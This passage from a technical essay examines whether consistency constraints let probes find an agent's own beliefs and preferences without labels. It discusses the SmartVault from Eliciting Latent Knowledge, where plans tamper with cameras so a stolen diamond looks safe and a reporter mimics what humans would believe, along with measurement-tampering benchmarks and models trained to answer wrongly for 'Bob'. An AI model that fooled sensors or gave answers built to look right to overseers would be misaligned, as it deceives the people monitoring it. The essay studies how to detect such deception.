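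Stoehr and colleagues argue that Farquhar's criticism of CCS affects their method less, because they mainly want accurate rankings and check for accuracy on unseen lists. This is a reasonable reply, but only for operators who have correct rankings to check against.

### Transitivity and pairs of options

Suppose a probe assigns each of an agent's states a single score $f$, and the researcher interprets higher scores as better states. If $f(a) > f(b)$ and $f(b) > f(c)$, then $f(a) > f(c)$, whatever $f$ is. The ranking is transitive even if the score is the number of pieces on a chessboard or the brightness of the floor. A transitivity requirement can therefore rule out a probe only if the probe takes pairs of states as input.

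Reading two states together isn't enough either if the network processed them separately. Take a linear probe on both sets of activations:

$$g(a,b) = w^{\mathsf T}h(a) + u^{\mathsf T}h(b) + k$$

A positive output means that $a$ is better. Swapping the states should reverse the sign, so $g(a,b) = -g(b,a)$. The probe must then have the form $w^{\mathsf T}h(a) - w^{\mathsf T}h(b)$. This is the difference between two single-state scores, so it is always transitive. Transitivity can constrain a linear probe of this kind only if the network processed the two options jointly.

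Many agents never compare options within their networks. The T-maze agent receives one history, and AlphaZero's network evaluates one position at a time, while a separate search program compares the results. An agent that has to choose between two visible objects is a better candidate for consistency-based probing, as is one that compares possible moves inside its network. Swapping the two objects would also supply a contrast pair, since a preference for the object on the left should become a preference for the object on the right.

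Three objects give three pairwise comparisons and eight possible sets of answers, and transitivity rules out the two circular ones. With eight objects, transitivity reduces about 268 million possible sets of answers to 40,320. The remaining sets still include the orderings by size, by brightness and by every other quantity that differs between the objects.

A real preference may also fail the test. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that language models' pairwise choices were often not transitive and sometimes circular. One possible reason is that a model uses more than one ranking, which would fit the claim in the title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). Suppose an agent uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of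 the time. Each order is transitive, but the test would penalize a probe that accurately read these overall tendencies.

### Preferences between gambles

Hänni proposes a more demanding set of constraints as part of the framework for finding concepts by their shape. The constraints use the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 for rational preferences between lotteries, or gambles with known odds. The model must be able to consider two gambles, $L$ and $M$, at once. The probe's output $r(L,M)$ is positive if the model prefers $L$ and negative if it prefers $M$. In the table, $qL + (1-q)N$ means playing $L$ with probability $q$ and $N$ otherwise.

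| Axiom | What it requires | Condition on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | $r(L,M) = -r(M,L)$ |
| Transitivity | If $L$ is better than $M$ and $M$ is better than $N$, then $L$ is better than $N$ | If $r(L,M)$ and $r(M,N)$ are positive, so is $r(L,N)$ |
| Continuity | If $L$ is better than $M$ and $M$ is better than $N$, a small enough chance of $N$ doesn't make $L$ worse than $M$, and a small enough chance of $L$ doesn't make $N$ better than $M$ | For some small $\varepsilon$, $r((1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon N,\, M)$ and $r(M,\, (1-\varepsilon)N + \varepsilon L)$ are positive |
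| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | $r(L,M)$ and $r(qL+(1-q)N,\; qM+(1-q)N)$ have the same sign |

Each condition becomes a term in the loss. For continuity, the researcher must fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, and Hänni admits that the chosen value will sometimes be too large. For independence, he suggests minimising the negative of the product of the two outputs. On this signed scale, that rewards outputs that agree in sign and are far from zero, so it would also serve the same purpose as the confidence term in CCS.

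A modified T-maze illustrates what the axioms do not determine. At the junction, a turntable sends the agent left or right at random, and a display shows the odds. The left arm contains a reward of 1 and takes 8 steps to walk, while the right arm is empty and takes 4.

| Gamble | Chance of going left | Expected reward | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 75% | 0.75 | 7 |
| $M$ | 25% | 0.25 | 5 |
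| $N$ | 0% | 0 | 4 |
| Half $L$, half $N$ | 37.5% | 0.375 | 5.5 |
| Half $M$, half $N$ | 12.5% | 0.125 | 4.5 |

An agent that wants reward ranks $L$ first, then $M$, then $N$, and an agent that wants to walk as little as possible ranks them in reverse. Both rankings satisfy independence, because mixing $L$ and $M$ each 50/50 with $N$ halves the difference between them without changing its sign. Both also satisfy continuity. If $L$ is mixed with a 1% chance of $N$, the mixture has an expected reward of 0.7425 and takes 6.97 steps on average, so $M$ still lies between the mixture and $N$ on either measure.

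Hänni himself raises this objection, noting that comparing gambles by the expected value of any random variable satisfies the axioms. With only two outcomes, every expected value is a linear function of the chance of going left. A probe that only read the odds off the display would pass every test, even if the agent didn't care about the result.

With more outcomes, more rankings satisfy the axioms. Suppose the turntable can also send the agent back to the start, which takes 12 steps and gives no reward. A ranking by reward puts the left arm first and the other two outcomes equal, while a ranking by fewest steps puts the right arm first, the left arm second and the start last. Both rankings can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies the axioms. In general, the axioms allow any assignment of values to the outcomes. Changing the zero point or scale of those values leaves the preferences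 the same, but any other change alters them.

Hänni also describes a version that needs only one gamble at a time. It looks for a utility $U$ that satisfies

$$U(qL + (1-q)N) = q\,U(L) + (1-q)\,U(N)$$

Unlike transitivity, this equation constrains a probe that gives each gamble a single score. It excludes, for example, the uncertainty of the outcome, which is zero for either arm alone but positive for an even chance of each. The expected number of steps, however, satisfies the equation. Hänni suggests using prompts or further training to make the model's preferences more salient. An agent without language can't receive such a prompt, and further training might change the preferences the researcher wants to read.

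The team had not tested either version. A particular agent's preferences might also violate the axioms. The decision theorist Gilboa and his co-authors credit axioms of this kind with helping to make expected utility the dominant economic model of individual choice, but they note that critiques by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg led economists to develop alternatives. Allais's examples involve choices that violate independence. If an agent chose in the same way, the loss would penalise a probe that read the agent's preferences correctly.

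### Travel costs between states

Some agents take a pair of states as input for a different reason. A goal-conditioned agent receives its current state together with the state it should reach, and its network may estimate the cost of getting from one to the other. The lowest possible cost, $d$, obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c), \qquad d(a,a) = 0$$

Travelling from $a$ to $c$ can't take more effort than going through $b$, because that is one of the available routes. A non-negative function that satisfies both conditions is a quasimetric. Unlike an ordinary distance, it may differ between directions, as when climbing a hill takes more effort than descending it.

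Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, explain why pairs of states offer more structure than single states. The value function for one fixed goal can be any function of the state, but the optimal costs across all goals must form a quasimetric.

They also prove the converse, that every quasimetric is the optimal cost for some task. For a quasimetric $d$, the proof uses an agent that can jump directly from any state to any other at cost $d$. The triangle inequality ensures that no detour is cheaper, so $d$ is the optimal cost. So a researcher who doesn't know the agent's costs can't use the inequality to reject any quasimetric.

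In the T-maze, suppose the corridor is 4 steps long and rises by 3 metres, while the left arm is level. The floor is blue at the junction and red at the start and the end of the arm.

| Measure | Start to junction | Junction to left end | Start to left end | Satisfies the inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| Metres climbed | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Whether the floor colour differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
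| Steps squared | 16 | 64 | 144 | No |

The squared steps violate the inequality, but a measure of floor colour unrelated to travel satisfies it. Any feature $f$ of single states gives a quasimetric, $\max(0, f(b) - f(a))$.

An even simpler problem arises if the data contain no pairs with the same start and goal. Any function with values between 1 and 2 then satisfies the inequality, since the right-hand side is at least 2. A probe could therefore pass by adding a large enough constant to an arbitrary output. Including such pairs, for which the cost must be zero, makes this harder.

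Among sensible measures of cost, the choice is still wide:

- *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers two, one for an agent that tries to reach the goal quickly and one for an agent that tries to spend as much time there as possible.
- *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (2024) extends the inequality to tasks with potential-based shaping rewards.
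- Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that still works when actions have random results.

For an agent with a fixed way of behaving, the last of these is

$$d(s,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid g)}{p(g \mid s)}$$

where $p(g \mid s)$ is the probability of finding the agent at $g$ at a random later time after it starts at $s$. If the agent can stay at the goal and always takes the same number of steps to get there, this distance is proportional to the number of steps.

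The inequality also can't show whether a probe reads the shortest route or the route the agent usually takes. In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that both kinds of distance satisfy it, and add a constraint on how states follow one another to single out the optimal distance. But if the agent behaves differently for each goal, the time it actually takes to reach them may violate the inequality. For instance, an agent might be able to get from A to B and from B to C, yet stand still when told to go from A to C.

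Wang and colleagues identify the optimal cost by adding information about single steps. They require that the distance between successive states not exceed the cost of the step between them, then make the distances between other states as large as possible. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. If actions have predictable results and the data cover enough states, the method recovers the optimal cost exactly.

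In their experiment with a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, the full method recovered the true costs accurately for many goals. A standard learning method did not, even with the triangle inequality built into its network, so the inequality was not enough by itself. A built-in inequality also would not help in choosing between the network's distance estimates because, as *NFTR* (2026) notes, such a network satisfies it before any training.

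The extra information is easy to supply if every step carries a penalty of 1, as in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026). But a researcher who has a complete map of the steps can calculate the shortest routes without a probe. If the agent treats some squares as dangerous or tiring, the penalty it assigns to each step is unknown, and the purpose of probing is to find it.

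The agent's real costs may not form a quasimetric. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) measured cost in a seven-by-seven grid as the number of steps plus the cost of processing information. When the processing cost was very high, the agent had to use nearly the same mix of moves in every square. Going from a corner to the square next to it then cost 73.9, because the agent kept bumping into the walls. Going first to the diagonal neighbour and then to the target, with a different mix of moves for each part, cost 10.92, or 85% less. The lower figure excludes any cost of switching between the two mixes, which would reduce the difference. For an agent with costs like these, enforcing the triangle inequality would penalise the correct reading.

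## The agent's own estimate and its models of sensors and other agents

Adding constraints excludes many arbitrary features, but it may not exclude a representation of someone else's belief. If a network tracks what another observer thinks about the reward, its representation of that belief can flip when the lamp moves and support a transitive ranking, just as the network's own estimate can. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues speculate that stronger consistency requirements in future methods will exclude trivial distractors such as "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of characters that a language model simulates.

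### Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an invented character called Alice. In the first experiment, the prompt introduced her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it stated whether Alice thought the review was positive or negative, then ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. Her opinion was chosen at random, regardless of the review. On Chinchilla, CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. CCS had given split results with the random words, but it did not here. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

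Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have been detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than a belief.

| Alice's opinion | Attached answer | Do the words match? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | No |
| Negative | Positive | No |
| Negative | Negative | Yes |

Exactly one version of each review has matching words, so a probe for matching words satisfies both terms of the CCS loss. It would also appear to predict Alice's opinion perfectly, because the version ending in "positive" matches only when she thinks the review is positive. The probe might instead detect which ending the model predicts, since everyone copies Alice according to the prompt.

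The second experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about. The prompt began with worked examples in which Alice answered correctly, except on texts about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies, so a probe that followed Alice would be right on one half and wrong on the other, whichever end of its output was taken to mean "correct". Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the other topics to decide which end to treat as "correct".

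Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, though CCS still did well on the other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer even on companies, but a plot of the activations showed groups that followed Alice's answers as well as groups that followed the topic.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the first one because matching words can't explain it in the same way and the errors are selective, so an operator who checked such a probe only on other topics would find it accurate. The experiment doesn't prove that the probes read a model of Alice's mind. The worked examples make her wrong answer a likely continuation of the text, so the probes may have found the model's prediction of what comes next.

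### Listing the candidates

Burns argues that a language model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. The model benefits from tracking whether an answer is true and whether people would think it true, but rarely from tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would think so. A researcher could find one such feature, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and repeat until they have found them all. Burns expects that picking the right feature would then take only one to three bits of information, and thinks that even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

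He also suggests ways to supply those bits without labels. One is to use questions that no person can answer, where a feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50 but a superhuman model's own belief should be confident.

Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that the list would be short, though neither side gives a count. Language models can represent many features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict text from the internet.

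Many directions may satisfy the constraint even if there are few beliefs. One critic of Burns's proposal gives the example of a network that stores each fact along its own direction, with the value 1 for true and −1 for false. Adding the directions gives a probe for truth, but reversing the sign for any subset of the facts gives another probe that is just as consistent. With ten facts there are 1,024 such probes. The critic thinks real networks are more likely to store facts in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects, but the groups could be combined in the same way. Roger's repeated searches kept finding new and fairly accurate probes, which also suggests that a list would contain many versions of the same feature.

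### What the camera will show

A prediction of what a sensor will show can be a rival to the agent's own estimate, just as another person's belief can. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which uses cameras and machinery to protect a diamond. A trained network receives the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure then chooses actions whose predicted images look good to people.

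Some actions make the diamond look safe on camera without protecting it, such as swapping it for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the images correctly in these cases, the network must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a network to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". The network needs no language to represent both whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe on camera. These two quantities are each coherent, and they usually agree.

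| Event | Is the diamond in the vault? | Does the camera show a diamond? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in view of the camera | No | No |
| Theft after tampering | No | Yes |

If a researcher pairs a vault where nothing happens with one where a thief openly takes the diamond, both answers flip. Forecasts of either quantity can also obey the rule for successive probabilities, since each quantity concerns a definite event. Only the case in the third row distinguishes them, and people may be unable to recognise that case.

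Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the network, a "reporter" that answers questions, and contrast two ways it could work. A direct translator converts what the network represents about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Both reporters fit the labels perfectly if people label only situations they understand and never make a mistake, but the human simulator fits better if people do make mistakes.

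A probe for one fixed question is a simple reporter. If a linear probe on the SmartVault network misses the network's own estimate, it will probably find what the camera shows rather than what people would conclude. The network has to compute the camera image to produce its output, but it can do that without working out what people would conclude from the image.

Christiano and colleagues consider comparing answers across similar situations as one remedy. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and puts a fake picture of it in front of the camera, and the picture later tears in one version of events but holds in the other. The diamond is gone in both, so a reporter that reports the theft only when the picture tears is probably simulating a person. A probe could also use the constraint that events after the theft must not change the answer about where the diamond was at the time of the theft. But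 a probe that reads whether the camera showed a diamond at that time also satisfies this constraint, because the picture was still intact in both versions.

More generally, a bad reporter can learn to satisfy whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they call their argument "very far from watertight". They leave open the possibility that a consistency check could make honest answers require much less computation than dishonest ones.

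"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using activations that the network computes late. The network predicts the camera image last, so a reporter that reads the diamond's location can often stop earlier. But the network may instead compute what people will believe before it computes where the diamond is. For example, a thief might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief then takes it.

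The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator gives different answers about vaults that look identical on camera. But a reporter can earn the same reward by varying its answers at random. A fixed linear probe has no source of randomness, but it could earn the reward by reading an irrelevant quantity that varies a lot, such as the time of day.

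### When several sensors agree

If one camera can be wrong, an obvious further constraint is that several must agree. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the activations that a network computes from each of $n$ cameras separately. The researcher looks for a feature with

$$f(z_1) = f(z_2) = \dots = f(z_n)$$

and adds a reward for variation between situations to exclude constants. This excludes faults in a single camera, such as dirt on a lens. It keeps anything the cameras have in common, which includes the diamond, the lighting in the room and any fault that affects all of them.

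Adding more cameras doesn't solve the problem if one fault can affect all of them. Suppose each camera wrongly shows a diamond after 10% of thefts, independently of the others. Three cameras are then all wrong after 0.1% of thefts. Now suppose a shared fault also makes every camera show a diamond after 2% of thefts. Three cameras are then all wrong after about 2.1% of thefts, and ten cameras are all wrong after about 2%.

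Tampering is worse than an ordinary shared fault because its frequency isn't fixed. The SmartVault searches for plans that look good, so if fooling all the cameras is easier than protecting the diamond, it may regularly choose plans that fool them. Christiano and colleagues consider using many cameras that watch one another, and they think installing independent sensors is sensible. But they don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all and because people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own system.

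In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), this work trains models on several proxies for an outcome, then tests whether probes and further training can predict the outcome itself when the training examples include only cases where the proxies are accurate. On those examples, a probe for "all the measurements are positive" and a probe for the outcome give the same answers, so only the test cases reveal which one the method has found. Mallen and colleagues note as a limitation that the benchmark doesn't train knowledge of the true outcome into the models. A method may therefore fail because the model never represented the outcome.

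The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes examining why the sensors agree as well as whether they do. Normally, several cameras show a diamond because light from the same diamond reaches all of them. If a thief installs a convincing fake, the images still agree, but for a different reason. The method would identify the usual explanation on trusted examples and raise an alarm when it no longer applies. The post acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

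One of its suggested tests uses the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules determine which cells are alive at each step. Two sensors sit 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a glider, which is a small moving pattern, has travelled from one to the other. In the test, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same delay. The readings are identical, so a constraint on the readings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

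Another suggested test has a robot, a diamond and rocks on a grid, with two cameras that record colours and a plate that measures weight. A network predicts the readings from the starting position and the robot's actions. The aim is to distinguish a diamond that stays in place from a set of objects that produces the right colours and weight. The Alignment Research Center expects this to be relatively easy and thinks that simply training a classifier should work, since there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator in such a simple world. A researcher could run CCS on the same grid and score its probe against both the diamond's position and the sensor readings.

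### What an opponent will do or believe

A game-playing agent may also represent its opponent. Suppose a researcher tries to find which side of a Go board the agent considers more urgent by reflecting the board from left to right and looking for a feature that reverses. The agent's prediction of which side the opponent will play on also reverses. The probability that the opponent will play on the left is a forecast too, so it obeys the forecast rule until the opponent moves.

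Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, makes these two features harder to separate. The same network chooses moves for both players, so the expected reply will usually be on the side that the agent considers urgent. Games against a much weaker opponent would produce more positions where the two features differ, if the agent can tell that the opponent is weak.

In a game like Go, both players see the whole board, so the agent doesn't need to represent the opponent as having different information. But suppose an agent in a card game holds either a high or a low card, and the opponent can't see which. If a researcher forms a contrast pair by swapping the card, the agent's own probability that it holds the high card changes from 1 to 0, while the opponent's stays at 0.5, so the confidence term penalises the opponent's estimate. This is equivalent to Burns's suggestion to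 use questions that people can't answer.

The test doesn't work when the other agent is confidently wrong. For example, two agents might see the lamp in the T-maze before someone moves the reward from left to right while only the first agent is watching. The first agent may represent that the reward is on the right and that the second agent believes it is on the left. Mirroring the episode reverses both the first agent's estimate and the belief it attributes to the second. Both are confident, so the CCS loss can't be used to tell them apart.

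Consistency over time can sometimes help here. The first agent can predict that the second will change its mind on reaching the empty left arm. The second agent's probability for "left" is 1 now and will be 0 later, so it violates the forecast rule, given what the first agent knows. But the recordings must include the moment of discovery, because if the second agent never reaches the arm, its false belief stays constant and passes the test. The researcher must also average over continuations of the same episode, because the second agent's belief could be a good forecast when averaged over all episodes that look the same to it, including those in which nobody moved the reward.

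### Memory, belief and plan in the T-maze

Even when the agent is alone in the T-maze, a probe could confuse its memory of the lamp, its belief about the reward and its plan to turn. Two more signals would separate them. A panel partway along the corridor shows whether the reward is on the same side as the lamp or the opposite side. A warning light at the junction shows that the arm with the reward is electrified, so the agent should take the other arm. The agent has to train with both signals to learn what they mean.

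| Lamp | Panel | Warning light | Memory of the lamp | Belief about the reward | Plan at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Same side | Off | Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Opposite side | Off | Left | Right | Right |
| Left | Same side | On | Left | Left | Right |
| Left | Opposite side | On | Left | Right | Left |

Mirroring an episode reverses the last three columns together, so mirrored pairs still can't distinguish them. Changing the signals can. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a lamp on the left and −1 for a lamp on the right, let $r$ be 1 if the panel indicates the same side and −1 otherwise, and let $h$ be 1 if the warning light is off and −1 if it is on. The memory is then $\ell$, the belief is $\ell r$ and the plan is $\ell r h$. Suppose the researcher requires a feature with the values 1 and −1 to reverse when the lamp changes, to reverse when the panel changes and to stay the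 same when the warning light changes. Then

$$f(\ell, r, h) = \ell\, r\, f(1,1,1)$$

so the only features left are the belief and its opposite. The three rules link all eight states into one group, but as with the linked cheese mazes, the researcher already knows the answers.

The design would be more useful with recordings in which nobody knows where the lamp was. The researcher could still change the panel or the warning light and require the feature to reverse or stay the same. This would rule out the memory and the plan without revealing the answer. However, it would leave one free choice for each recording, so the arbitrary-feature objection would apply again.

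A simpler check uses timing. If the warning light comes on in half of the episodes, the agent can't know which way it will turn until it sees whether the light is on. So a probe that confidently and correctly reads the reward's side between the panel and the junction isn't reading the final plan. Before the agent reaches the panel, it can know only where the lamp was.

But the agent may not form the belief. It could store the lamp's side and the panel's signal separately and combine them with the warning light only at the junction. A linear probe can't read the product of two separately stored quantities, as with the black and white discs in Othello. The researcher could give the agent an earlier use for the belief, such as a small bonus for walking along the wall on the reward's side. That would encourage the agent to represent the belief, but it would also add a plan that always coincides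 with the belief.

### Whether agents carry fewer rivals

An agent without language may have fewer features that rival its own estimate. A language model predicts text by millions of writers who disagree, so representing their beliefs helps it. A policy trained from scratch in an empty maze doesn't imitate or meet anyone, so it gains nothing from representing what another observer would think. A small network also has little room for features it doesn't need. The Alignment Research Center's expectation about the grid with the diamond supports this view, although it is only a prediction.

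However, the rivals in the SmartVault and the T-maze are sensor readings, memories and plans that an agent may need in order to act, rather than other people's beliefs. Some agents also have an incentive to model other people even without language. A network trained on human games or on recordings of many drivers has to predict people who differ in skill and in what they notice, much as a language model has to predict different writers. An agent trained on human ratings has a reason to represent what the raters will think.

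The number of competing features also matters less than their salience. In the Pong experiment, the position of the ball was enough to mislead the probe. An agent trained alone from scratch probably represents fewer other minds than a language model does, so the Alice experiments probably overstate the risk that CCS would find another mind's belief in such an agent. But that is no reason to expect CCS to find the agent's own belief instead of its plan or a predicted sensor reading.

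### Models trained to make systematic errors

At least in language models, a feature that tracks the truth when the model's output doesn't can exist alongside such rivals. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice (not the Alice who dislikes companies) and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56.

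On Alice's prompts, the correct answer matches the model's output, so a probe that reads one can't be distinguished from a probe that reads the other. Mallen and colleagues therefore trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, where the two differ. Probes on the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output instead. This gives some support to reading activations before the network has computed its output.

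They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

$$\frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $A$ is the probability that the probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. On the hardest questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The table shows how much of the gap between them each method recovered on Bob's hard questions.

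| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on paired differences | 54% | 36% |

The results in the first column are encouraging, since none of the training examples came from Bob's prompts or from the hard questions. But somebody had to select training prompts in which the model answers truthfully, and an operator may not be able to do that. The second column is closer to how people would want to use an unsupervised method. CCS recovered little of the gap there, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose the direction of its output. They conclude that CCS and PCA don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. They think the main advantage of these methods is that they tend to find features that don't depend on whether the prompt mentions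 Alice or Bob.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts as anomalies. They combined the probe outputs from every layer, recorded their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example departed from it. With the best probes, this method ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's 95% of the time. It worked less well on three datasets where the models' answers for Bob and Alice didn't differ much, so the detector seems to respond to more than the name. The SmartVault equivalent would be an alarm that goes off when the network predicts an image of a diamond in an unusual way.

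All of this evidence depends on text in ways that matter for agents. The models had already learned from ordinary text, and in most experiments the fine-tuning changed their weights only slightly, so a feature for the correct answer could survive from the earlier training. Asking about truth in the prompt also helped the probes, but an agent can't receive such a question. In Mistral 7B, ending varied prompts with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the share of the gap recovered from −5% to 39% for CCS trained on all questions, and from −5% to 67% for PCA.

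A similar experiment could still train an agent in the same two stages, first to find the reward in the T-maze and then, briefly, to turn the wrong way whenever the floor is red. If a probe fitted in mazes with blue floors still indicated the reward's side on red floors, it would be detecting something other than the agent's plan. That could be the agent's memory of the lamp, unless the mazes also included the panel. An agent that learned both rules from the start would be a harder case, since it would never have needed to represent the reward's side separately from the turn.

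## Fixing the sign and meaning of a feature, and testing the result

Even if a probe gives confident and opposite outputs for every T-maze episode and its mirror image, the operator still doesn't know whether a high output means "left" or "right", or whether the output represents the reward's side at all.

### Why "and" settles the sign for sentences

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to find out, without labels, which end of a CCS probe's output means "true". Suppose the probe puts two statements, $x$ and $x'$, in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so "$x$ and $x'$" is false and "$x$ or $x'$" is true. The researcher gives the model one of these combined statements and sees which group the probe puts it in. They say this works in principle if the model can handle conjunctions, but they report no test of it.

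The method works because "and" is not symmetric between true and false. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, while "A or B" is false only if both parts are false. Swapping true and false throughout therefore turns each into the other, so the researcher has to know which one the model received, which in text is clear from the word itself.

If the reward is on the left in one T-maze episode and on the right in another, no obvious third episode combines them the way the conjunction "$x$ and $x'$" combines two statements. Lighting both lamps in one maze would only create a situation that the agent never met in training. Also, if the maze and the agent's training are symmetrical, "left" and "right" play identical roles, so we cannot use the mirrored pairs to tell which is which.

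A few features of states do have a natural "and". For example, an agent can cross a route made of two stretches of path joined end to end only if it can cross both stretches. So if a probe puts the two stretches in different groups, the joined route should fall in the blocked group, which lets the operator identify that group without knowing beforehand which stretch is blocked. But this fixes the sign only if the operator already knows that the probe detects whether a path is passable. If it instead detected whether a path contains a coin, the joined route would fall in the same group as the stretch with the coin, and the operator would mislabel "coin" as "blocked".

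Labels are a simpler way to fix the sign. For a perfect probe, one labelled episode is enough. If the probe is right in 80% of episodes, one label gives the correct sign 80% of the time, a majority vote over three gives it 90% of the time, and a majority vote over five gives it 94%.

The episodes used to choose the sign should be separate from the ones used for scoring. If the researcher picks whichever sign scores better on the scoring episodes, a probe that guesses at random will average 54% accuracy on 100 episodes and 59% on 20.

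### When a feature is active and what it changes

An operator can identify a feature without using words, by observing when it is active and what happens when someone alters it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did both with an agent that plays Sokoban, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a bad push can make the level unsolvable.

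Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent plans even though it has no built-in model of the game. They thought it might store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

The agent played 3,000 episodes, and its later actions in each episode provided the labels. Linear probes then learned to predict these labels from the 32 activations that each layer holds for each square. On 1,000 new episodes, these probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they were not simply computing the answer from the position.

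To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each type, which came from 25 designs and their rotations and reflections.

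| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly work better than random ones, especially at the last layer. For the agent's route, results across the five random vectors had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so a single random vector would have been a poor control.

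Another experiment supports interpreting these features as plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' readings gradually became better predictors of its later behavior. Their evidence that the agent evaluates and rejects plans is weaker because it comes from selected examples.

The study by Bush and colleagues is a good model for testing a probe on an agent without language, but its probes were supervised, so they had to guess what the agent stores before they could label it. Their labels also describe what the agent will do rather than what it represents about the world. In the T-maze, the same procedure would label the turn the agent is going to make.

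An intervention can also fix the sign without labels. If pushing the activations towards one end of the probe's output makes the T-maze agent turn left, that end probably means the reward is on the left. This assumes that the agent is seeking the reward and that the push doesn't simply trigger a left turn.

### How many anchors each constraint needs

An anchor is a state whose correct value the operator knows independently, such as a finished chess game or a maze square from which the reward is visible. The number of anchors needed depends on how much the constraint leaves undetermined. The numbers below are for a probe that can compute anything.

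| Constraint | What it leaves open | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite values in separate pairs | One choice per pair | One per pair |
| Opposite values in one large linked group | One choice | One |
| A quantity conserved within each episode | One value per episode | One per episode |
| Forecast rule | One value per ending | One per ending, so two for the random walk |
| Best of the options considered | One value per final situation | One per final situation |
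| Preferences between gambles | One value per outcome | One per outcome |

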